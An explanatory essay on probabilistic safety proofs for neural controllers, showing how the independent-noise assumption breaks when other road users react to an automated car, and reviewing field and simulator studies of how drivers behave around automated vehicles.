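# Safety proofs for neural controllers when other agents react to them

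## How a probabilistic safety proof models the world around the controller

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It maps measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, to an action, such as how hard to brake. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward. The trained network often drives, flies or walks well, but good test results do not guarantee safety. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights that nobody set by hand, and a failure that happens once in a million runs will probably not show up in ten thousand test runs.

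Researchers in formal verification try to prove that the controller is safe. Some proofs, like that of the "avoid property" in *Closing the Loop* (2026), cover every trajectory that the model allows. Others are probabilistic and show that the system stays safe with at least some stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Both kinds of proof are about a mathematical model, which has to include the controller's surroundings. On a road or in a warehouse, these include other agents: drivers, pedestrians, robots and programs that share the space but that the ego controller (the usual name for the controller being verified) does not command. Most probabilistic proofs can represent these agents only as noise.

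### The closed loop

Time runs in steps. At each step the system has a state x, a list of numbers that describes it well enough to work out what can happen next. For an automated car that follows another car on a motorway, x could hold the gap between them and the two speeds. The ego controller π maps the state to an action u = π(x), here an acceleration. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control, then moves to a new state

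x' = f(x, u, w)

where f stands for the laws of motion and w for the disturbance, meaning any input that the ego controller does not choose. The controller maps x' to its next action, and so on round the loop. Once training has ended, π is just a function, and the whole closed loop becomes x' = f(x, π(x), w). Everything in it is then fixed except w.

The variable w covers quite different things. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) gives modelling errors, external perturbations, sensor noise and actuator faults as examples. In the motorway example, w also includes the acceleration of the car in front.

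A probabilistic proof needs a probability law for w. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), which deals with neural network controllers, uses the standard law, in which w is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution μ at every step. Such noise is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Whatever has happened before, the next draw has the same distribution. Rolls of a die behave like this, and gusts of wind roughly do if the steps are far enough apart.

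Because the noise is independent from step to step, the next state x' depends only on the current state x and a fresh draw of noise. The closed loop therefore has the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, knowing the past does not improve any forecast of the future.

The Markov property allows the probability of a disturbance to vary with the state. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slips backwards with probability 1/4 on the flat and more often on a slope. The process is still Markov because the chance of slipping at each step depends only on the robot's current position. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which allows the same kind of variation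 because the current state and action together determine the distribution of the next state. A model can therefore include stronger gusts on bridges, as long as the rule that determines the probabilities from the state and action stays fixed.

### What the proof bounds

The safety probability is the probability that the state stays in a given safe set, either for a fixed number of steps H (the horizon) or forever. The system may start from any of several initial states, so the relevant value is the lowest safety probability among them.

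A vehicle could meet a requirement only to be safe by staying parked. Many papers therefore use the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set. Badings and colleagues call a specification satisfied if this probability is at least a threshold ρ from every initial state.

The probability of staying safe forever can be zero even when the probability of reaching the target safely is well above zero. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a bounded safe set and additive Gaussian noise. Because the noise is unbounded, a large enough draw eventually pushes the state out of the safe set, but the system can reach the target before that happens.

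### The certificate and its bound

For a nonlinear system with a continuous state, nobody can in general compute these probabilities exactly. The usual way round is a supermartingale certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state, roughly a danger level, and satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- V(x) ≤ ε at every initial state.
- E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) at every state outside the unsafe set, where E is the average over the draws of w.

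The last condition gives the certificate its name. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never greater than its current value, like a gambler's money in a casino where no bet favors the gambler.

The bound takes only a few lines. Start the loop at an initial state and freeze it at the moment it first enters the unsafe set, a device that Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, also use. No step raises the expected value of V, so after any number of steps that expected value is still at most ε. But V is never negative, and it is at least 1 on every run that has failed, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most ε, after ten steps or after ten million. (The general theorem behind this is Ville's inequality: a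 non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.)

Suppose a cleaning robot moves along a walkway ten metres long, with its dock at 0 and a staircase at 10. The floor is so slippery that each step takes the robot one metre towards the dock or one metre towards the stairs with equal probability. The robot stops if it reaches the dock. The function V(x) = x/10 satisfies the conditions because it is 0 at the dock and 1 at the stairs, and in between, a step leaves its value unchanged on average. So a robot that starts one metre from its dock falls down the stairs with probability at most 1/10, which here is also the exact probability.

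If the floor tilts so that six steps in ten go towards the stairs, the probability of a fall rises to about 34 per cent. V(x) = x/10 is no longer a certificate, because its expected value increases by 0.02 at every step on the walkway. The robot has not changed, but a certificate's validity depends on the disturbance law as well as the controller.

The definition has several variants. The four conditions limit the probability of failure but don't ensure that the system reaches a target, so for reach-avoid problems Badings and colleagues also require the expected value of V to drop by at least a fixed positive amount per step until the system gets there. They also scale V differently, so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1−ρ) on the unsafe set. For a threshold ρ of 99.9999 per cent, V must rise by a factor of a million between the two, and such a steep function is hard to check.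 They therefore train a second neural network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise by only about 14. This allowed them to verify thresholds that high.

Over a finite horizon, the expected value of V may rise slowly. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) recall the standard version of this result in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*. If V starts at α or below and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (α + βH). With α = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and H = 100, this probability is at least 98 per cent.

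### Independent noise as a premise

The assumption that the disturbance w is independent noise normally appears in the problem statement, before any theorem. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) assume "for simplicity" that the distribution of the disturbance is "state and time independent". In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue and Ong (2026) make the assumption part of the definition of the reach-avoid probability. They define this probability using the product measure, which is the law of an infinite sequence of independent draws from one distribution. Without that law, their theorems would need a new definition of the probability they bound. Their first sentence lists autonomous vehicles among the applications.

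Some recent work partly relaxes this premise. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) observe that model-based certificates "share a common assumption" that the verifier knows both the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbance. They still assume known dynamics, but replace the known distribution with a finite sample of past disturbances. Because that sample may be unrepresentative, their guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The method also still assumes that a fixed distribution exists, since the samples must be independent draws from the same distribution that will govern the system in use.

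People keep the assumption because it makes the proof local. A claim about infinitely many futures reduces to one inequality per state, containing one expectation. Badings and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and check the expectation at the centre of each, with a margin large enough to cover the rest of the cell. To bound the expectation, they also divide the range of the disturbance into cells, multiply the probability of each by an upper bound on V after a disturbance from that cell, and add the products. Those probabilities come from μ, so the same list of numbers works for every state and time step.

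The same list is also used for every controller. During the search for a certificate in this framework, whenever the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the learning program adjusts the certificate and the controller together but leaves the distribution μ unchanged. This seems reasonable for sensor noise, since thermal fluctuations in a camera chip have the same statistics whichever network is steering.

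Independence also allows a proof to combine single-step bounds into a bound over many steps. If the controller can keep the probability of a bad step to at most δ in every safe state, Mestres and colleagues show that H steps in a row go well with probability at least (1−δ)^H, because nothing in the history can raise the probability of a bad next step above δ. To guarantee 80 per cent over ten steps, δ must be at most about 2.2 per cent. Mazouz and colleagues apply the same idea backward. The probability of failure within k steps is the probability of failure within k−1 steps from the next state, averaged over the draw of w that determines that state.

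### Other agents in the place of noise

Mazouz and colleagues model other agents explicitly, as moving obstacles. Obstacle j has a configuration o, such as its position and orientation, that follows a rule o' = g(o). An extension adds random noise to this rule. The ego system's state and action do not appear in g, so a car that forces its way into a gap would meet the same obstacle on the same path as a car that hangs back. With noise, the obstacle's possible paths would have the same probabilities for both cars.

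Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, use the motorway example, but with a conventional controller and a safety filter instead of a neural network. The filter caps the ego car's acceleration, and w is the acceleration of the car in front. They treat w as "exogenous", meaning that the ego car's acceleration does not directly affect it, and as independent noise whose distribution is available to the filter only through 10,000 samples. The target was 80 per cent safety over ten steps, with 85 per cent confidence in the sample. The filter met the safety target in 9,997 of 10,000 simulated trials. It was also much less conservative than a worst-case design, allowing on average for braking of 2.10 m/s² by the car in front rather than 8 m/s², the hardest braking possible in the simulation.

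In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the guarantee covers windows of ten steps, or a tenth of a second. The lead car's acceleration is an independent random draw at each step. Under the simulated distribution, the probability that a single draw is braking harder than 2.10 m/s² is about 0.75 per cent, and the probability of ten such draws in a row is below one in 10^21. The modelled lead car therefore practically never brakes that hard for even a tenth of a second, though real drivers often do at traffic lights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover accelerations that depend on one another over time, or a distribution that shifts.

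Dependence over time is the milder problem, because adding variables to the state can often account for it. If x includes the lead car's current braking, the next draw of w can depend on that braking. Car-following is also close to the best case for treating w as exogenous, since the driver in front mostly looks ahead. But a driver in the next lane who wants to merge is watching the ego car to judge whether it will give way. That driver's decision enters the equation through w, just as a gust of wind or a noisy sensor reading does. What happens to the bound ε when w is another driver's decision?

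## What makes a disturbance reactive

A disturbance is reactive if its distribution depends on what the ego controller does, has done or is expected to do. For example, another driver's decision is reactive if the driver watches the automated car and responds to it. If the driver would have done the same whatever the car did, a verifier can treat the decision like a gust of wind, and the safety bound still holds. The word was used earlier in learning theory, where Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, studied environments whose observations may have any probabilistic dependence on past observations and actions.

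Another driver's behavior is a reactive disturbance if changing only what the ego car does, with the same driver in the same mood and the same traffic, would change the probabilities of the driver's choices. A disturbance doesn't have to come from an intelligent agent to be reactive. When a drone hovers near a wall, for example, its downwash bounces back and pushes it about, and the strength of the push depends on the drone's thrust.

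### A gap that opens or closes

Suppose drivers in the next lane want to merge in front of an automated car. In half of these encounters the car closes the gap, and in the other half it leaves the gap open. In 10 per cent of all encounters the other driver pushes in. A crash needs both: the gap closes and the driver pushes in anyway. (Real rates are far lower, often so low that nobody can count the crashes and a verifier has to calculate their probability from the separate rates.)

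Suppose the gap closes in half of all encounters, the driver pushes in 10 per cent of the time, and a crash follows whenever both happen. A verifier who treats the driver's behaviour as independent noise multiplies 0.5 by 0.1 and gets a crash probability of 5 per cent per encounter. But the driver may push in only when the gap closes, because seeing it close makes him hurry. He then pushes in on 20 per cent of the occasions when it closes, and each of these ends in a crash, so the probability is 10 per cent. A cautious driver who pushes in only when the gap opens never crashes.

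Now the engineers install a new controller that always closes the gap. The table gives the probability of a crash per encounter and, in brackets, over ten encounters.

| When the other driver pushes in | Old controller, closes half the time | New controller, always closes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time, whatever the ego car does | 5% (40%) | 10% (65%) |
| 20% of the time when the gap closes, otherwise never | 10% (65%) | 20% (89%) |
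| 20% of the time when the gap opens, otherwise never | 0 | 0 |

All three drivers produce the same two rates in the old controller's logs. Those rates alone are compatible with any crash probability from 0 to 10 per cent under the old controller and from 0 to 20 per cent under the new one. Assuming independence halves the estimated risk from the driver who races the closing gap, but it could also lead a verifier to reject a controller that is safe among cautious drivers.

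Logs of how often both events happen together would be enough to determine the figures for the old controller, but not for the new one. The 20 per cent figure holds only if drivers keep racing a closing gap just as often after learning that it always closes. If half of them give up, the risk falls back to 10 per cent, and if anger makes them race more often, it rises above 20 per cent.

The figures for ten encounters also assume that the encounters are independent. Suppose instead that one driver in ten always pushes in, the rest never do, and the old controller meets the same driver ten times. The risk of a crash is still 5 per cent per encounter, but only about 10 per cent over all ten, because nine drivers in ten are harmless. In general, if each of ten encounters has a 5 per cent risk, the probability of at least one crash can be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, depending on how the encounters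 are related.

### What may still count as noise

A better model separates the driver's reaction from the driver's unpredictability. Let y be the state of the other agent, such as the position and speed of the merging car, and let it change according to

y' = g(y, x, u, ν)

where x and u are the ego car's state and action, and only ν is random. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use this form for a self-driving car and a pedestrian. In their model ν stands for the pedestrian's intentions, and the car's movements affect the pedestrian through g.

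For the driver who races the closing gap, ν can be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh at each encounter. The function g makes him push in if the gap is closing and ν is below 0.2. He pushes in 10 per cent of the time under one controller and 20 per cent under the other, but the distribution of ν is the same under both. A verifier can therefore still use every method that needs independent noise, as long as it treats ν, rather than the driver's behaviour, as the noise.

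Only things that the ego car cannot influence belong in ν. These usually include the other driver's destination, a badly timed glance at a phone, and sensor error. If the ego car can irritate the driver, that irritation belongs in y as part of the driver's state, even though no sensor measures it. Even the mix of temperaments around the car can depend on the controller, because a hesitant car that holds up a queue will have more impatient drivers around it than a brisk one.

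### Five cases

The equation still assumes that the other agent reacts only to the present values of y, x and u, and that g never changes. Real agents may satisfy these assumptions or not, and it helps to distinguish five cases by what the probabilities depend on:

- A law fixed in advance. The probabilities do not respond to the ego controller. If they are also the same at every step, this is independent noise and all the premises hold.
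- A law that depends on the present state and action. Independence fails, because the ego car's movements change the odds. The Markov property survives.
- A law that depends on the history, or on what the other agent believes about the ego vehicle. The Markov property fails as well, because two situations with the same present state can have different futures.
- A law that changes when engineers replace the controller. This breaks invariance, the premise that a rule measured with one controller still holds with the next.
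- A law that changes as the other agent learns over many encounters. This breaks stationarity, the premise that the rule stays the same over time.

The probability law of wind gusts is fixed in advance, even if the weather changes. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) simulates a disturbance whose typical size follows a sine curve over time. Its law changes over time and the controller has no access to the schedule, but the changes would come at the same moments with any controller. A verifier who knows the schedule can account for it by adding a clock to the state. Stronger gusts on bridges are a borderline case. Their law formally depends on the state, but the wind blows over the bridge whether or not the car is there, and the car's movements only determine which gusts it meets.

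Another example is a lead car whose driver looks in the mirror and taps the brake when the car behind comes too close. The gap is part of the state, so the distribution of the braking depends on the present state and the independence assumption fails. This matters for a filter like that of Lee and colleagues, which uses the same set of samples at every gap. With such a driver, braking is most common when the gap is short, which is also when it is most dangerous. This is fairly easy to fix if the distribution of braking at each gap is known. The argument for the bound ε then holds as it did for the robot on the slope.

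A driver who tailgates smooth cars is harder to model because smoothness can only be judged over time. Suppose two ego cars have the same speed, gap and acceleration now, but one has driven gently for the past minute and the other has jerked. The driver will follow the gentle one more closely, so the present state no longer gives sufficient information. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes in the same terms how the Markov property fails among agents that keep changing their policies. Engineers can try to restore the property by adding a running average of the car's jerkiness to the state.

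That works if the driver reacts to how the car has driven, but he may instead react to what he thinks the car is. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) recounts a dispute over whether drivers respond to an automated vehicle's actual driving or to their own trust in the technology. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) varied a lead car's appearance and driving style separately in a simulator. A model can easily include the car's appearance, but trust is much harder to include, and one news report about a crash could quickly change it.

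A new controller may change the tailgater's law, g, or only the inputs to it. If he responds only to the smoothness he sees, g stays the same and he leaves a jerkier controller more room, though the raw data would still look different. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) makes this distinction for drivers among automated trucks, who might change how they follow or might follow a different mix of vehicles in their usual way. If how they follow has not changed, the old logs remain useful.

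A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis yield may step off the kerb before a particular car has done anything, because other cars with the same software yielded last month. She is responding to the policy, the controller's whole rule for choosing actions.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives a formal model of an environment that reacts to the deployed policy. Its motivating examples include pedestrians and other cars around an automated vehicle. The transition law of the Markov decision process is written P_π because it changes with the deployed policy π, and the rewards can change too. The notation separates how well a policy does in the environment that an earlier policy produced from how well it does once the environment has responded to it. The two are easy to confuse, and a verifier who tests a new controller on old logs measures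 only the first.

They illustrate the difference with a problem that has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. With ε = 0.2, a policy that always chooses b earns 0.5 per step on average, while one that chooses a a quarter of the time earns 0.525. Action b never earns less than a, but its reward rises as the policy chooses a more often. A log of states and actions from one policy would not reveal this. Similarly, a car with a reputation for sometimes closing the gap in traffic might get more room even when it would have yielded. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites Millard-Ball's converse argument that if a car always yields, everyone else's best strategy is to take the gap.

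Waymo, the robotaxi company, has made such a change on public roads. The journalist Katherine Bindley recalled in an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would reliably let the other go first. The company then made its cars more assertive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a San Francisco pedestrian who was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. This one anecdote shows the mechanism, since his expectations came from the old controller and the car was running the new one, but it doesn't show how common such surprises are.

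Other agents adjust their expectations gradually after a policy changes, so the disturbance they cause is not stationary. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi with probability p, which is her estimate of the chance that it will yield. After each encounter, p moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the car yielded, or towards 0 if it did not. After years of cars that always yield, p is 1 and there are no conflicts, meaning cases where she steps out and the car does not yield. An update then makes the cars yield only half the time, at random. In the next encounter she certainly steps out, so the risk of a conflict is 50 per cent. After ten encounters the risk is about 34 per cent on average, and in the long run it settles near 25. Logs from before the update contain no conflicts, and logs from long afterwards show half the risk of the first encounter after it. Rank, Triantafyllou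 and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this kind of lag by letting the environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy.

### Folding the other agent into the plant

Someone might object that this is only a modelling error, because an agent with a fixed strategy can be modelled as part of the system, however much it reacts. If the state is the pair (x, y) and the equations of motion include g, the only disturbance left is ν, which is independent noise, and the certificate works as before. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) make the same point about reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*: if the other agents are not learning, even if they choose at random, the environment is Markovian and single-agent methods suffice.

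In principle, the state y can include another agent's memory. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, so a machine with two internal states can play it. The state can also include what an agent learns. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table of estimated values and updates it by a fixed formula. If y includes the table, learning is y changing under a fixed rule. The pedestrian's estimate p would be one more number in the state. On this view, a reactive disturbance is a sign that the model is incomplete.

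Folding an agent's strategy into the model is mathematically correct, and it is the right approach when the verifier knows the strategy, the state includes the agent's memory, and the strategy stays the same when the controller changes. A warehouse operator who has the program of every robot on the floor should put those programs into the model. When the agents are people, each of these conditions is doubtful.

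The function g is unknown for a human driver, so the verifier must estimate it from data, which contain reactions only to what the old controller did. If that controller always left the gap open, its logs don't show what drivers do when the gap closes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found a related mistake in the theory of repeated games. Researchers in that field usually judge a player by its regret, which is its loss compared with that of some other sequence of actions. When the adversary adapts, the standard definition calculates the other sequence's loss as if the adversary were still reacting to the original actions, which they say "is not a feasible situation". A simulator that replays recorded traffic around a new controller has the same flaw, because the recorded drivers are still reacting to the old car.

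Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the alternative actions, and they prove that no player can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that sets the loss in every later round to 1 if the player's first action is a particular one, and to 0 otherwise. A player who starts with that action finds out too late to avoid the loss. A driver behaves similarly if he blocks a car for the rest of the journey after it cuts in front of him once. So unless the other agent's memory is limited, there is no general guarantee that a controller can learn to deal with it by trial and error.

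The player can do better if the adversary remembers at most m rounds. It can repeat each action for more than m rounds, until the adversary remembers nothing else, and then judge the action by its average loss. But modeling such an agent as part of the plant takes a lot of computation. Arora and colleagues note that a separate state for every possible history makes the number of states grow exponentially with m. Two actions and a memory of twenty rounds already give more than a million histories. Checking a continuous state space cell by cell, as Badings and colleagues do, has the same problem. At a hundred cells per variable, three extra variables multiply the number of cells by a million.

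The controller also can't observe much of the driver's memory, because it comes from encounters at which the ego car was not present. The proof can be valid without the controller seeing this memory, but the certificate must then satisfy V ≤ ε at the start for every memory the driver might have. If some drivers always race a closing gap, the only bound that holds for every driver when the controller always closes the gap is 100 per cent. The verifier could average over drivers instead, but this requires knowing how common each kind of memory is. That depends partly on how the company's other cars have behaved, and therefore on the controller.

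If the controller stays the same and the other agents have adapted to it, its influence on them does not invalidate the proof, because the verifier can measure their behaviour around that controller and certify it. However, certification normally comes before deployment. A program that searches for a certificate and a controller together may also go through many candidate controllers, and the other agents would behave somewhat differently around each one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the distribution of the other agents' behaviour as D(π) and call the difficulty a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since a safe controller depends on how others behave and their behaviour depends on the controller.

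If y includes the other agent's beliefs about the controller, g stays fixed. But the verifier must then model, as part of g, how people form beliefs about a new controller from press reports, friends and their first few encounters with it. The old controller's logs contain no such data.

With software agents the dependence can be more direct. Another robot that has a copy of the ego controller can calculate what the controller would do in situations that never arise, and act on the answer. The robot's behaviour then depends on the whole function π as well as on the action u. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses such environments under the name "Newcomb-like", after a thought experiment in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty according to what it expects the player to choose. Arora and colleagues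 describe a hostile version, in which an adversary repeats the calculations of a popular learning algorithm called EXP3 and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. Actions that EXP3 becomes more likely to choose therefore incur a higher loss, so it drifts towards choosing at random, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas repeating any single action throughout would have led to a much smaller loss.

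How much this matters on a road depends on how much g changes when the controller changes. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call the resulting change in the data an endogenous distribution shift, because it comes from inside the system. If the shift is small, a verifier can perhaps cover it with a margin. For human drivers and pedestrians, its size has to be measured by experiment.

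## Whether people behave differently around automated vehicles

Chu, Liu, Gao and Xu (2026) conclude in *Communications Engineering* that automated vehicles "drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios". If they are right, a proof about an automated car cannot rely on measurements of how people drive in ordinary traffic. Several other studies find that people leave less room around automated cars, at least in some situations. The differences are mostly modest, and their causes are much harder to identify.

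Drivers who behave differently around an automated car may be reacting to how it moves, or to recognising it as automated, however it moves. The difference may also be an artefact of the comparison, because researchers often record automated cars on different roads and at different speeds from human-driven ones. The cause matters for a proof because a verifier can keep the same function g for the other driver, without modelling his beliefs, only if he reacts to motion alone.

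### Gaps and headways in recorded traffic

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* compares drivers who pulled in front of a Waymo with drivers who pulled in front of a human-driven car nearby. The data are 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each, all from sensors on Waymo's cars, with 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, which could explain some of the difference, but a similar difference remained when the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

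A safety proof depends more on the shortest gaps than on the median. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68.0 per cent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 51.8 per cent of those in front of human drivers. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent for human drivers. A verifier who shortened every gap in the human-driver data by two metres would therefore overestimate how often the most dangerous cut-ins happen. The paper recommends that automated cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres, but this would change the controller, and drivers might respond to the buffer as well.

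The typical driver who cut in was also 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when cutting in on a human-driven car. A car in front that is 6.9 km/h faster pulls away by almost two metres every second unless its driver brakes, though the paper treats the larger speed difference as a sign of greater risk. Some drivers do brake, and in one cut-in that the paper replays in detail, the driver slowed after pulling in and the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5 before the Waymo braked and stabilised it.

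The recordings show only the gaps that drivers took, not the ones they turned down. If a Waymo leaves more room ahead than a human driver would, other drivers get different gaps to choose from, and the paper acknowledges that this could produce part of the effect. The human targets could also be up to 75 metres from the Waymo, where the traffic may have been denser.

Recorded traffic shows a smaller difference in how closely people follow. The usual measure is the time headway, which is roughly the time the following car needs to reach the point where the lead car is now. Reddy and colleagues report in their review that Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) found in Waymo's data that human drivers kept a headway of 2.23 seconds behind an automated car and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven one. At 50 km/h, the difference is about two metres.

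Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, asked whether such differences mean that drivers have changed their behaviour. Using data from Lyft's automated cars, they tested three other explanations. Drivers following automated cars might have been recorded in different conditions from those following human-driven cars, the automated cars might vary their speed less, or they might have other driving characteristics that differ, such as how they accelerate. The researchers sorted the data into comparable groups and ran simulations, and found that all three contributed to the shorter headways behind automated cars, with a steady, consistent lead car being particularly important.

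Suppose, for example, that every driver keeps two seconds behind a car that moves steadily and three seconds behind one that keeps speeding up and slowing down, no matter who or what is driving it. If automated cars move steadily 80 per cent of the time and human drivers 50 per cent, the average headway is 2.2 seconds behind automated cars and 2.5 seconds behind human drivers. The averages differ even though drivers follow both kinds of car by the same rule. In the terms of the previous section, g is the same and only its inputs differ.

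The roads can have a similar effect. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) notes that recordings of automated cars at different speeds often come from different environments. Comparisons of who follows whom therefore partly reflect where the recordings were made. For example, the automated cars in its data kept shorter headways when following at medium and high speeds, but this may be partly because the high-speed recordings came from highways.

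Even in a controlled experiment, a change in the mix of vehicles can look like a change in how people drive. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, 63 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets drove among traffic in which automated trucks made up between 20 and 80 per cent of the vehicles. As the share of trucks rose, the time that drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent of their following time. This happened because drivers always kept longer gaps behind trucks, and the share of following time they spent behind one rose from 8 to 48 per cent. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change. A verifier who had only the total would probably have concluded that drivers adapt to automation.

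### The same car with a different label

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested whether recognising a car as automated matters by changing its appearance while keeping its driving the same. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet three-kilometre road in the Netherlands and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius driven by a professional. In some runs, the Prius had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. He drove at the same speeds in every run.

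At the start of each run, the Prius approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited to join the road. The participant lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out. The time the Prius would then have needed to reach him was his critical gap, the smallest gap he would accept. Critical gaps were smaller when the car appeared to be automated (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in a thousand experiments). For safety, participants never actually pulled out in front of the car, so the experiment measured what they judged acceptable rather than what they would have done if they had risked a collision.

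The participants did not follow the car that looked automated more closely. Half kept a longer headway behind it and half a shorter one (p = 0.722). *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence of shorter headways. The GPS receivers were accurate only to about four metres, or a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Waymo's data.

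Soni and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why recognising an automated car affected how drivers pulled out but not how they followed. A driver who pulls out in front of a car relies on it to brake, so it matters whether he thinks a computer will do so reliably. A driver who follows has to keep the distance himself, whatever car is in front. If this is right, a verifier should expect the largest reactions in merging and crossing, where the ego car has to respond to someone else's decision.

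Before the last three runs with the apparently automated car, 17 of the 18 participants read a short text. One version described the car as cautious and able to predict other road users accurately, and the other warned that it could not always detect its surroundings. The mean critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds among those who read the favourable text, but only from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds among those who read the warning. After reading the favourable text, participants also left less room when they pulled back in after overtaking the car, 1.3 seconds on average instead of 1.7.

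These groups had only nine and eight members, and they differed before they read anything, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. But the car's appearance and driving had not changed, so a paragraph of text was apparently enough to make some drivers accept a smaller gap. A model whose only inputs are positions, speeds and actions cannot represent this effect.

Reddy and colleagues tested 47 drivers in a simulator at Delft, varying the appearance and driving style of the other cars separately. Each participant drove a route four times, ending on a single-lane road behind another car. The cars on the route looked either automated or ordinary. They drove either in an automated style, keeping constant headways and strictly obeying the speed limit, or in a more variable human style. The researchers then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following equation, to each drive. The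 fit gives several numbers for each driver, including the preferred time gap when moving and the distance left when stationary.

Drivers stopped 1.3 to 1.6 metres closer to the car in front when it looked automated, depending on the version of the model. The car's appearance had no clear effect on the time gap drivers preferred, with estimates of −0.06 and +0.10 seconds in the two versions. Driving style had no significant effect on stopping distance or time gap. This agrees fairly well with the field test, where recognising the car as automated did not change how drivers followed it at speed either.

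The experiment provides less evidence about driving style than its design suggests. On the final road, where the measurements took place, the speed of the car in front did not depend on the scenario. "Driving style" therefore refers to what participants had seen other cars do a few minutes earlier, and the result concerns learned expectations rather than reactions to motion. The effect of appearance is also uncertain. The estimated interaction between automated appearance and automated style is about +1.4 metres, which nearly cancels the appearance effect, so drivers may react much less to a car that has both, as a real robotaxi does. But that interaction could be due to chance (p of about 0.15).

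Practice in the simulator made a bigger difference than appearance. Drivers stopped between 2.1 and 2.8 metres closer on their second and fourth drives than on their first. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios, so practice should not bias the comparison much, but the results still come from people who were getting used to the simulator.

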